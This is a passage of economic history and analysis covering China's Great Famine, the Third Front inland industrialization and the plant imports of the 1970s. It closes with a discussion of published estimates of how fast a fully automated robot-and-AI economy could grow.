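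The government blamed the weather and called 1959–61 the "three years of natural calamities". An and colleagues asked agricultural experts in each province to rate the weather year by year, rather than use the official weather index, which might count crops lost to bad policy as weather damage. The survey took place in 1999, and the experts may have remembered the weather as worse than it was because the harvests were so bad.

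### Why more people died where more grain grew

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) studied 19 provinces and found that those producing more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine. In normal years, production per person and death rates were unrelated. A poor harvest would normally cause the most deaths in places that grow little food. To avoid relying on falsified reports, they estimated each province's production from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using relationships from years outside the Leap.

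The 1990 census provides a check on this result because it shows how many people born in each year had survived. Among farming families in 511 counties, unusually few people born around the famine years had survived in places with good conditions for growing grain. This test does not use official death records, which the government might have falsified.

They attribute this to the state setting grain quotas in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and taking a larger share from productive regions. In their example, two farming regions and a city have equal populations, and the government wants each to have about 134 tonnes of grain.

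| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest, tonnes | 240 | 163 |
| Quota, tonnes | 106 | 29 |
| Harvest in a bad year, tonnes | 200 | 136 |
| Grain left in a bad year, tonnes | 94 | 107 |

The bad year reduces both harvests by the same percentage, but Region A loses more tonnes and its quota stays the same. Region A therefore ends up with less food than Region B, although it grew more. The city still receives its full 134 tonnes.

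Meng and colleagues estimate that this system caused 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. Using county records, Kasahara and Li estimate in *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2017) that deaths above the normal level in 1960 would have been 29 per cent lower if the state had set quotas as it did in 1957. They also find that during the Leap, the share of grain the state took from a county depended on its harvest two years earlier and hardly at all on its current one.

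Meng and colleagues also argue that the villages as a whole had enough food to prevent mass starvation. They calculate that the 1959 harvest left villagers with an average of 2,329 calories a day, almost three times the 804 they think a person needed to survive. This threshold seems too low, since Kasahara and Li find that county death rates rose sharply once average consumption fell below 1,800 calories. Their average may also be too high. An and colleagues' figure of 193 kilograms of grain per villager works out at about 1,900 calories a day, and peasants needed some of that grain for seed and animals. Food was therefore probably scarcer than Meng and colleagues suggest, but unequal quotas still helped determine where people starved.

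### How many people died

Estimates of famine deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Facts and Details' *Great Famine of Maoist-Era China* attributes the wide range to disagreement among researchers about how many people would have died in normal times and how many famine deaths the official statistics missed.

Estimates of the famine's death toll depend heavily on the assumed normal death rate. China had about 550 million villagers, so raising that rate by one death per thousand people a year removes about 1.65 million deaths from a three-year total. Two researchers using the same records but assuming normal rates of 10 and 15 per thousand would differ by more than 8 million. Any correction for unrecorded deaths depends on whether officials missed a similar share before the famine. Some estimates cover only 1959–61, while others also include deaths in 1958 or 1962. None of these totals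 includes the 30 to 33 million births that Kasahara and Li say the famine prevented or delayed.

### Selling grain, then buying it

China increased its grain exports as the famine began. According to Kasahara and Li, exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959, because the government wanted foreign currency to repay Soviet loans and buy industrial equipment. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) put net exports in 1960 at 2.66 million tonnes. Over three years, the 9.6 million tonnes exported during the Leap could have fed about 17 million people doing heavy work, or 39 million at the bare survival level that Meng and colleagues use.

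To estimate how many deaths the exports caused, Kasahara and Li compared counties that grew different crops. If a county grew 1 per cent of China's soybeans in 1957 and soybean exports later rose by 100,000 tonnes, they assigned it 1,000 tonnes of the increase. Death rates rose more in the counties with the largest export burden per person, and from this pattern they estimate that the rise in exports between 1957 and 1959 caused 14 per cent of the excess deaths. A second method, based on how death rates varied with food consumption, gives 12 per cent. Exports rose by only about an eighth as much as the amount of grain the state took, so most of the extra grain stayed in China.

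The government did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, after most of the deaths. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the villages, and Meng and colleagues report that it used up 30 million tonnes of reserves. It also began importing grain, averaging 4.2 million tonnes a year from 1961 to 1966. At 220 kilograms per person a year, this was enough to feed about 19 million people. These imports used foreign currency that could otherwise have bought machines.

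### Isolation, false information or haste

Isolation explains little of the famine. Death rates peaked in the spring of 1960, before the Soviet experts left, and in 1959 China was still importing large quantities of Soviet and East European machinery. The experts' withdrawal probably contributed to the industrial slump, but the government was also moving workers back to farming at the time, so its separate effect is hard to determine. Grain output recovered to its 1957 level by 1965 without Soviet experts, which is further evidence against isolation as the main cause. However, buying grain abroad did help China, allowing it to reduce procurement sooner.

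There is much more evidence that false information played a role. Fan and colleagues argue that inflated yield reports kept the central government from recognizing the famine and organizing relief for two years. The government was also less able to check the reports because its 1957 purge of supposed rightists had sent many statisticians and other able officials for re-education. But the leaders also ignored accurate information. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap at a party meeting in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and intensified the campaign. Other leaders rejected reports of poor harvests or blamed local officials for failing to enforce policy.

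The attempt to expand industry faster than the food supply was itself harmful, apart from the false reports. China's urban population grew by 15 per cent in 1959, according to *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016), and the state had to feed the new residents from a harvest that was shrinking partly because they had left the land. In *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, Yang (2008) names the decline in available grain and the priority given to cities as the main causes of the famine.

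An and colleagues tested false beliefs and haste separately in their model. In one simulation, planners expect collective farming to raise productivity by 40 per cent when it actually lowers productivity by 5 per cent. In another, they know the true figure but for one year give less weight to future industrial output. Grain output collapses in both simulations, and falls much further when the two mistakes are combined. The government was making both, and An and colleagues point out that its industrial targets would have looked impossible without the belief that harvests were about to soar.

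Kasahara and Li's county estimates also suggest that more than one policy contributed to the famine. Excess deaths in 1960 would have been 46 per cent lower if farm production in 1959 had stayed at its 1957 level, and 60 per cent lower if the state had taken the same share of the harvest as in 1957. Better weather would have reduced them by 10 per cent. These effects overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Keeping more workers on the farms would have saved many people, but millions would probably still have died unless the state had also taken less grain.

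## China's inland factories and the return to imported plants, 1964–1978

By 1964 China had no large foreign supplier of machines. Soviet help had ended in 1960, and the United States had banned trade with China since the Korean War. The government was still rebuilding farming after the famine, and its first draft of the third five-year plan, for 1966–70, gave priority to food, clothing and everyday goods. Within months the leadership dropped those priorities and began building a second set of heavy industries deep in the interior. This programme, the Third Front, dominated the central government's industrial policy until 1971.

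### Preparing for invasion

In April 1964 the army's General Staff reported that most Chinese industry was in fourteen large coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Mao responded by dividing the country into three war zones. The First Front lay along the coast and the north-western border, the Second Front behind the coast, and the Third Front in the south-western mountains, where the army could retreat and keep fighting. The programme later spread to the north-west as the Soviet threat grew. Mao also wanted every province to build its own small arms base.

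Historians disagree about how willingly other leaders supported Mao's plan for inland factories. Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), describes broad support for responding to a foreign threat. Meyskens, in *Mao's Third Front* (2020), argues that Mao used the threat to overcome colleagues who still preferred consumer goods and the coast. They backed him firmly only in August 1964, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident led the United States to step up its war in Vietnam. Mao then gave the planning to a new committee under Yu Qiuli, the oil minister, and left his critics out of it.

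Meyskens estimates that the Third Front employed about 15 million workers and that nearly 400 state firms moved inland from coastal cities. He puts its cost at 20.5 billion yuan and writes that it cost more than the first five-year plan and the Great Leap combined. These two statements cannot both be right, because the Soviet-supplied projects of the 1950s alone were worth 20.2 billion yuan. The decimal point is probably misplaced, and the cost was 205 billion yuan.

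### How much investment went inland

The original draft of the third plan assigned 70 per cent of investment to the coast and 20 per cent to inland regions. The Third Front actually received 52.7 per cent of national construction spending in 1966–70 and 41.1 per cent in 1971–75, according to Naughton's figures, quoted in *The Political Development Cycle* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2023). Sichuan, the largest province in the south-west, received 7.5 per cent of national investment in 1963–65, 13.3 per cent under the third plan and 7.9 per cent under the fourth.

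These shares overstate how much investment the campaign redirected, since the inland provinces would have received some anyway. Batson (2020), in *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*, a review of Meyskens's book, reports that the target provinces received 30 per cent or less of investment before and after the campaign and about 50 per cent during it. Another estimate, for a differently defined western region, shows the share rising from 23 to 37 per cent between 1965 and 1971. The campaign therefore moved roughly 14 to 20 per cent of the country's investment to places planners would not otherwise have chosen.

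Most of this money did not go directly into weapons. Arms production's share of all state investment peaked at 11 per cent in 1969–71. The planners wanted the interior to make its own steel, power, bearings and machine tools so that it could still supply an army if the coast fell.

### Factories in the valleys

Planners had to choose sites that were "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves". They also wanted railways nearby because they were in a hurry. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, found that 32 per cent of the large and medium plants founded between 1964 and 1978 were in the Third Front region, compared with 13 per cent of those founded earlier. Few of the plants in the region were in the Sichuan Basin, its only large area of fairly flat land.

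The No. 2 Automobile Works shows how far planners took the rules. They first chose Xiangxi, in western Hunan, which had mountains and a railway under construction. The search team then worried that its valleys were not steep enough, and moved the project to Shiyan, in Hubei, where the valleys gave better cover from aircraft. The factory's workshops ended up in several valleys, which protected the plant from a single bomb but meant that every casting had to travel by road. A truck factory works best with its foundry, machine shops and assembly line close together, because parts pass between them all day.

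Many projects cost several times their budgets and finished years late. At the Hailin bearing factory in Gansu, 80 kilometres from the nearest city, the local water was contaminated, and lorries brought in drinking water from then on. The Chengdu–Kunming railway crossed such difficult terrain that 2,100 workers died building it. Engineers had to rebuild parts of the line to correct design errors, and later builders abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

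Some plants never became complete factories. In 1985, some twenty years after the campaign began, the Jiuquan steelworks made 620,000 tonnes of pig iron but only 5,900 tonnes of steel, and Shuicheng made 500,000 tonnes of iron and 35,000 of steel. An integrated steelworks normally turns most of its iron into steel, so the later stages of both plants must have been missing or barely working.

### What the Third Front cost the economy

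Naughton concluded in 1988 that the Third Front had done more lasting damage to China's economy than the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 against supposed enemies in the party and society. In *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024), he adds that many of the plants produced nothing and that others assembled tiny batches almost by hand. He also thinks the usual cost figures are too low, because the Third Front took some of the country's best workers and machines. At the Changchun car factory, the most skilled workers competed for places at the No. 2 works. An official review in 1984 classed only 48 per cent of Third Front projects as successful.

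The Soviet Union had also built heavy industry far from its borders, with better results. Naughton points out that the Urals had supplied iron to Moscow for centuries, and that in the 1950s Magnitogorsk was still the cheapest source of steel for the Moscow region, even after transport costs. The Soviet Union also needed its eastern factories once Germany invaded, while the invasion China feared never came. The fear may still have been reasonable, but Naughton doubts that small, half-finished machine plants would have been much use in a nuclear war.

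Estimates of the loss vary widely. Cheremukhin and colleagues cite Naughton's calculation that the programme lowered industrial productivity by 10 to 15 per cent. Their own estimate averages 3.8 per cent for 1964–78, with a peak of 5.1 per cent in 1971 and a long-run loss of 2.2 per cent. A rough calculation gives a similar long-run figure. They take the region's plants to be about 20 per cent less productive because resources were poorly allocated, and put the region's share of national industrial output at 9 per cent in 1979. A 20 per cent shortfall in plants that make 9 per cent of output lowers the national total by about 2 per cent.

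That calculation counts only what existing factories fail to produce. Machine works that opened years late also left other factories short of machines, and in a near-closed economy that loss could be large. This may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

The 9 per cent share is uncertain. Fan and Zou state in their working paper that the region's eight provinces produced about 37 per cent of national industrial output in 1985, which can't be reconciled with 9 per cent six years earlier unless the two figures cover different things. With a share of 37 per cent, the same shortfall would reduce national industrial output by about 8 per cent.

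### Did the inland towns benefit?

The factories may still have helped the places that received them. As with the Soviet-supplied steel plants, comparing these places with others could mislead if planners had favoured promising ones. The Third Front's siting rules reduce this problem because planners sought steep hills and an existing railway. Fan and Zou studied 73 inland prefectures (districts with about four million people each) and found that early urbanization and industry did not predict where the factories went after accounting for terrain and distance to a railway.

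Each prefecture's exposure was measured by the share of its workers employed in large and medium plants in 1985, which averaged 1.1 per cent. An exposure one percentage point higher was associated with a 1.6-point higher share of the workforce in private manufacturing in 2004, when that share averaged only 2.7 per cent.

Fan and Zou's second method used the dates when places got a railway. Planners could not wait for new lines, so places that had a railway by 1962 received more factories than places that got one between then and 1980. This comparison raises the estimate to 2.1 points. For each extra point, private firms in the exposed prefectures were also about 10 per cent more productive, and manufacturing wages were about 3 per cent higher. The method assumes that getting a railway some years earlier did not itself help a town develop. They find no sign that earlier lines served richer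 places, but the extra years of rail service could have affected development directly.

Planners built a large plant in Shiyan after nearly choosing Xiangxi. In 2004 private manufacturers employed 5.6 per cent of workers in Shiyan and 2.0 per cent in Xiangxi. The figure was 1.4 per cent in a synthetic control for Shiyan, made up of prefectures that received no large plant. This is only one pair of places, but it agrees with the wider results.

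The gains may not have lasted everywhere. Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026) found in *Industrial clusters in the long run* that counties with plants from the 156 Soviet-supplied projects were 80 per cent more productive than similar counties in 1982 but 20 per cent less productive by 2010. Fan and Zou might have found different results if they had measured a few years after 2004.

Even a lasting local gain would not show that the country gained, because the same machines would have produced something on the coast. Fan and Zou could not observe that alternative, but they reasoned that because the inland region was less productive, the move could raise national output only if inland factories benefited the surrounding economy more than coastal ones did. Within the region, however, they found no larger benefit in the less developed prefectures. The published version, *Industrialization from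 scratch* (Fan and Zou 2021), concludes that the programme reduced regional inequality but probably made the economy as a whole less efficient.

### What China made for itself

Self-reliance had some clear successes outside the Third Front, the most important of which was the Daqing oilfield in the north-east. Drillers struck oil there in September 1959, and Yu Qiuli then brought in tens of thousands of workers and ex-soldiers, who lived at first in tents and mud huts. By 1963 Daqing produced about 4.4 million tonnes a year, two thirds of the country's oil, and by 1976 about 50 million. China had depended on imported fuel before Daqing, but by the mid-1970s it was exporting crude oil to Japan.

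Soviet geologists took part in surveys of the Daqing region in the 1950s, and Chinese crews drilled with Soviet-made rigs, but the Chinese developed the field themselves after 1960. Oil also suited a campaign of this kind better than truck-making did, because crews can repeat the same task across hundreds of similar wells, and a mistake at one well does not stop the others.

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Moscow had promised a sample bomb and technical data in 1957, but withheld the sample in 1959. By then it had trained Chinese nuclear scientists and supplied a research reactor and much of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Chinese engineers had to finish the plant and design the weapon themselves, and the uranium came from mines in Guangdong and elsewhere. The hydrogen bomb owed less to Soviet help, since Moscow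 had never promised its design. A poor country could build both weapons by giving them its best scientists and first claim on materials, but the government could not treat hundreds of industries this way at once.

Machine tools are a better test of whether a country can equip itself. According to official statistics, Chinese output rose from 28,000 machines in 1957 to 183,000 in 1978, or about 9 per cent a year. Soviet output had grown at least three times as fast between 1928 and 1940. The totals don't measure precision, and many local workshops made simple machines of poor quality. Soviet engineers had re-equipped China's main lathe factory, at Shenyang, and its standard lathe in the late 1950s was a version of a Soviet model. Chinese factories could build such machines for decades without further help, but they fell behind as foreign makers introduced electronic controls.

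Small fertilizer plants owed less to the Soviet Union. The chemist Hou Debang, who had trained in the United States before the war, led development of a process that used local coal to make ammonium bicarbonate, a cheap nitrogen fertilizer. Counties could build the plants with mostly Chinese equipment. By the late 1970s, China had about 1,500 of them, which made more than half of its ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertilizer.

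The government also limited trade within China by pressing each region to supply itself, partly because officials had seen during the famine how dangerous it was to rely on grain from elsewhere. Cotton-growing areas therefore had to plant grain. After the government relaxed this policy, the ratio of cotton to grain yields in 15 provinces suited to cotton rose from 0.14 in 1979 to 0.25 in 1984, while it fell in other provinces. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that local self-sufficiency had reduced farming's efficiency by 0.5 to 7.5 per cent, depending mainly on how easily farmers could switch crops.

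### Buying whole plants again

In January 1973 the State Planning Commission proposed spending $4.3 billion on foreign equipment over the next three to five years. That was about three times what the Soviet Union had promised for the first 156 projects, though inflation accounts for some of the difference. The programme grew to include 26 large projects, among them 13 fertilizer complexes, four synthetic-fibre complexes and a steel rolling mill for Wuhan. Most of the equipment came from Japan, the United States and Western Europe.

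Political changes made these purchases possible. The United States ended its embargo in 1971. Lin Biao, the defence minister and a leading promoter of the Third Front, died that September after an alleged coup attempt, and President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. With war less likely, planners could move money from defence to consumption.

China spent so much on chemical plants because farmland was scarce. Cotton competed with grain for land, so cloth had been rationed since the 1950s. Synthetic fibre could be made from oil instead, and more fertilizer would raise the yield of existing fields. Importing fertilizer would have used foreign currency every year, whereas a plant was a single large purchase that let China make its own.

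China's choice to import ammonia plants shows the limits of its small factories. Each imported complex could make about 300,000 tonnes of ammonia a year. A typical small plant made 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes, so one complex matched 60 to 100 of them. The imported plants used roughly 40 gigajoules of energy per tonne of ammonia, while the small ones needed about twice as much. The imported plants turned their ammonia into urea, which is 46 per cent nitrogen. The small plants made ammonium bicarbonate, which is only about 17 per cent nitrogen and loses some of that to the air in storage, so farmers had to carry nearly three times the weight for the same amount of nitrogen.

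A county could build a small fertilizer plant without foreign currency, use poor local coal and sell the product nearby, which mattered when the railways were crowded. But small plants were expensive to run, and many lost money. The imported complexes needed a large initial investment, a steady supply of natural gas or oil, and operators who could keep a single huge production line running. A stoppage at one of them could cut off fertilizer for a large region, rather than the single county affected when a small plant broke down.

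China could have kept adding small ammonia plants, as it had for fifteen years. It had also designed medium-sized ones based on Soviet equipment from the 1950s. But its engineers had never built a 1,000-tonne-a-day plant, which depended on large centrifugal compressors that only a few foreign firms made. Western companies introduced this design in the 1960s, after the Soviet experts had left China.

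Official figures suggest that the imported fertilizer plants raised output quickly. Production, measured by nutrient content, rose from 5.2 million tonnes in 1976 to 8.7 million in 1978 as the plants started up. Part of the rise was recovery from 1976, when political conflict and the Tangshan earthquake disrupted industry.

China's foreign trade reached about $14 billion in 1974, 40 per cent more than in 1973, but its trade deficit grew from about $80 million to nearly $1 billion. Trade with the United States rose from $5.0 million in 1971 to $933.8 million in 1974, then fell to $337.3 million in 1976, according to the dissertation *Economic Normalization*. Orders for new plants fell sharply in 1975, and radical leaders attacked reliance on foreign technology. Exports of oil, much of it from Daqing, helped pay for the plants already ordered.

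China had never stopped trading with capitalist countries, so these purchases were less of a break with the past than they look. Jason Kelly's book *Market Maoists* describes how the Communist Party cultivated this trade from before 1949, often through Hong Kong, and argues that these contacts prepared the way for China's later opening. By the mid-1960s, after the split with Moscow, most of China's trade was with non-communist countries. In 1963 it had ordered a synthetic-fibre plant from Japan and an ammonia plant from Britain. The Cultural Revolution interrupted this buying, but China's longest period of acquiring little foreign equipment lasted only from about 1967 to 1972.

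### Growth from 1953 to 1978

Cheremukhin and colleagues report that Chinese output grew by 5.6 per cent a year between 1953 and 1978, or 3.6 per cent per person. Farm output grew by 2.1 per cent a year, barely faster than the population. They report 9.0 per cent growth for "manufacturing", but this figure fits their other data only if it covers everything outside farming. Official statistics put growth in industry alone at about 11 per cent. Cheremukhin and colleagues warn that all these data are uncertain, especially for the Great Leap.

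They estimate that investment rose from 5 per cent of output in 1953 to nearly 30 per cent in the late 1970s, while defence took about 6 per cent. If trade was balanced and defence's share stayed constant, consumption fell from 89 to 64 per cent of output, and consumption per person grew by about 2.2 per cent a year. The 1953 investment figure looks low, because other estimates put investment at 25 per cent of national income by 1957. If investment's true share in 1953 was 15 per cent, consumption per person grew by about 2.7 per cent a year. These averages also hide the famine in the middle of the period.

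Productivity outside farming rose by about two thirds over the 25 years, or 2 per cent a year, which accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the sector's growth. Extra workers and capital account for the rest. In farming, productivity hardly changed. The paper's table shows a rise of 9 per cent over the whole period, but the yearly growth and the sharp drop in 1960 described in the paper would leave productivity slightly lower in 1978 than in 1953.

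Cheremukhin and colleagues divide the period into years of Maoist policy and years when more pragmatic leaders relied on bonuses and technical management. Non-farm productivity rose by 76 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) in the pragmatic years and fell by 25 in the Maoist ones. They attribute the difference mainly to incentives and organization. But the pragmatic years include 1953–57, when Soviet plants and experts were arriving, and 1962–66, when China was recovering from the Leap and buying some Western equipment. Better management and better access to foreign techniques largely coincided, and the model doesn't separate their effects.

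China also moved far fewer people out of farming than the Soviet Union had. Farming employed 83 per cent of the workforce in 1953 and still employed 75 per cent in 1977, while its share of output fell from 68 to 30 per cent. The average non-farm worker produced about 2.3 times as much as the average farm worker in 1953 and about seven times as much in 1977, roughly the Soviet ratio in 1928, before Stalin's industrialization drive began. After 25 years of industrialization, China had hardly begun to move workers from farms to factories, which had been the easiest source of Soviet growth.

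## Calculated growth of an automated economy that supplies itself

Soviet and Chinese planners could not order more toolmakers the way they ordered more lathes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and the economy made them along with the rest of its equipment. No such economy exists, so the results are projections. Binder bases them on American data from 2017 and assumes that production methods stay the same except that robots and AI replace the workers.

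### An input-output table with two industries

Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other industry. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

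The table describes a hypothetical economy with only a steel industry and a machinery industry. It shows who uses their products, in billions of dollars a year.

| Product | Used by steel industry | Used by machinery industry | Left over | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Machinery | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The steel industry owns $2 of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, or $200 billion in all. The machinery industry owns $1 for each dollar of output, or $50 billion. A tenth of this equipment wears out every year, and the $25 billion of machinery that the two industries use each year only replaces what wears out. If households buy all the spare steel and $20 billion of the spare machinery, the remaining $5 billion adds to the $250 billion stock of equipment, and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year.

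Now suppose households buy nothing. Each dollar of machinery takes 40 cents of steel, and the steel industry uses a fifth of its own output, so the economy has to make 50 cents of steel for each dollar of machinery. Making both takes $2 of equipment, half of it in each industry. Of each dollar of new machinery, 20 cents replaces worn-out equipment and 80 cents adds to the $2 stock, so the stock grows by 40 per cent a year. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

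The example also shows why an economy cannot jump straight to its fastest rate. Most of the 250 billion of equipment in the example is in steelworks, so the economy makes 50 billion of machinery and 100 billion of steel. In the fast-growing version, the same amount of equipment would make 125 billion of machinery and 62.5 billion of steel.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation has the same form. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output. *A* gives the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, *D* the equipment it must replace, and *B* the equipment it must own. If all industries grow at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, output has to satisfy

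*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Every industry can have a positive output at only one value of *g*, the von Neumann rate. Feldman's ceiling of 1/*V* is a simpler version, for an economy with one kind of capital good that never wears out.

### Results from the American tables

Binder uses tables with 398 industries and adds two, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works almost around the clock. A server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and does the thinking of about 130 workers. The growth rates below are per year and compound continuously, so a rate of 0.56 means output rises by 75 per cent in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another.

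| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Staffed round the clock | Running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

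The middle column is based on a government survey of how much factories could produce in an emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. In that column, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years, even after accounting for mining costs and construction delays. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the second and third columns, because robots can work through the night but machines still have to cool down.

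At the assumed prices, the cost of robots and computing has little effect on the growth rate. If both cost ten times as much, however, the growth rate with plants running as they do now falls from 0.56 to 0.33 per year. Binder's article describes the effect of a tenfold cost increase as insignificant, but according to his table it would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

The delays in the table are short. Binder assumes that materials in buildings wait an average of six months before they become useful, and equipment one month. A delay slows growth because capital that starts work today was produced earlier, when the economy was smaller. If all capital waits *τ* years, and the economy would grow at *g*₀ without the wait, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* × e^(*gτ*) = *g*₀.

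The Stalingrad tractor plant took 22 months after its opening to reach its design rate. If every machine and building in Binder's economy sat idle for two years after it was built, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.37 per year, and the economy would double every 1.9 years. That is still far faster than any economy on record has grown. The calculation assumes that new equipment only sits idle, but at Stalingrad untrained workers were also wearing it out.

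Energy could slow growth more than the table suggests. Binder describes the doubling of mining capital as an allowance for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels. But when he models a fully electric economy directly, at projected 2030 costs, the growth rate falls from the table's 0.70 to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. These figures leave out construction delays. If delays reduce the solar rate by the same proportion as in the table, it falls to about 0.38, a doubling every 1.8 years. The article gives a similar figure. Binder has also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough.

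Other rich countries have similar rates. In a coarser calculation with 45 industries and free labour, Binder finds 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France. The American rate is 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the more detailed calculation. He attributes this gap to the broader categories, although the two calculations also use different data on capital. He expects finer tables to raise the other countries' rates too.

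### Products that the averages hide

Broad categories can also make growth look too easy, because they treat everything in an industry as interchangeable. One critic argued in the reader comments on the series that advanced computer chips would probably be the main bottleneck. Chip plants take a long time to build and depend on specialized machines, so extra money might not get them built much faster.

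Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips need only a small part of the economy's capital, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry more. He conceded that the bottleneck might exist but be hidden within a larger sector. He also acknowledged that if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, the cost could slow growth greatly. At his prices, the computing that replaces one worker would then cost over $3 million instead of about $3,300.

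Cost is a poor guide to this kind of bottleneck, as it was with Soviet machine imports. A government can start building ten chip plants at once, but if they all need a machine that nobody in the country knows how to build, none can produce chips until that machine is available.

This problem is hard to see in American tables because they count domestic and imported machines the same way. When Binder sets trade to zero, the model replaces imports with goods made by the average American method for their category. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips come from one Dutch company, but the model in effect assumes that American machinery makers could produce them as readily as their usual products. In the fourth part of the series, Binder writes that robots, vehicles and chips could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer, and that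 this is hard to work out from first principles.

The assumption of fixed methods probably makes the estimates too low. Today's factories include offices, canteens and vehicle cabs that robots would not need. Binder calculates that without them the rate would be 1.15 with round-the-clock staffing, before accounting for construction delays. Powering that economy with present-day solar panels lowers the rate to 0.48, because the panels take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves. Machine-tool factories take about a month by the same measure, so in these data machine tools are far less of a bottleneck than they were for the Soviet Union. But the month is an average for the whole industry and may not apply to the most precise machines.

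### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery is now 1.1 per cent of American output but would be 17.1 per cent in the fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Binder therefore also modelled the transition to that mix, using 71 broader industries and keeping household consumption at or above its present level.

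Machinery and metals output can double within months, because both industries start small and the economy can direct a large flow of investment into them. Electricity generation grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital per unit of output. Binder estimates that it would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. He treats electricity generation as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy.

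The transition is not fully closed, because Binder holds existing American trade fixed, so domestic factories have to supply only the additional production. After output doubles twice, the same imports would be a quarter as large relative to output. The Soviet Union did not have such steady imports after 1931.

A simpler model shows how much an outside supplier matters. Suppose an ordinary economy with a constant output *Y* gives a share *s* of it each year to an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *r*. The sector's capital *K* then grows by *rK* from its own production and by *sY* from outside. If it starts from nothing, after *t* years it has

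*K* = (*sY*/*r*)(e^(*rt*) − 1)

With a capital-output ratio of *k*, the sector produces *K*/*k* a year. Total output has doubled when this equals *Y*, which happens after

*t* = (1/*r*) ln(1 + *rk*/*s*) years.

About 13 per cent of American output now goes into structures, equipment and housing, which Binder takes as a rough upper limit for *s*. The table shows how many years total output takes to double when *k* is 3, roughly the present American ratio.

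| Share of output given to the automated sector | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 per cent | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 per cent | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 per cent | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26.5 | 14.6 |

Outside help makes total output double sooner but does not change the sector's eventual growth rate. With very little help, output still doubles, but later, because the sector soon makes most of its own capital. If the outside economy contributes 13 per cent for one year and then stops, total output doubles after 6.8 years at the faster rate, compared with 5.1 years if the help continues.

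The faster column combines growth of 0.5 a year with the American capital-output ratio of 3, and the two are not quite consistent. A sector that grows at 0.5 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 50 cents a year per dollar of capital, so its ratio cannot be above 2. The American ratio includes housing and offices. With a ratio of 2, the first doubling takes 4.3 years instead of 5.1.

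A more serious weakness is that the formula counts capital in dollars. It therefore assumes that the sector can make every kind of equipment it needs from the first day, and that outside help only adds to the quantity. Soviet industry could not make all its own equipment, so it needed foreign machine tools. If the automated sector needs even one part that only the outside economy makes, it can grow no faster than the supply of that part, whatever the value of *r*.

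### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar also estimated a doubling time of about a year in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a year before Binder's series. They describe the paper as a rough research note and make two estimates of how fast robots and factories could reproduce with current physical technology and plentiful AI.

For their first estimate, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has billions, which must be a slip). At that rate, the capital would take about two years to produce its own value. They shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night and AI could manage them better. They treat the two years as a doubling time, but machines made in the first few months could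 help to make the rest. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give a doubling time of 1.4 years before any of these improvements.

Their second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But building more robots also requires new factories, and a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one or two. Allowing for this, they lengthen the doubling time to one to two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They put less weight on this method.

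Their agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. They are also less certain than the headline figure implies. In one place they expect the first doublings to take about a year, and in another "a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

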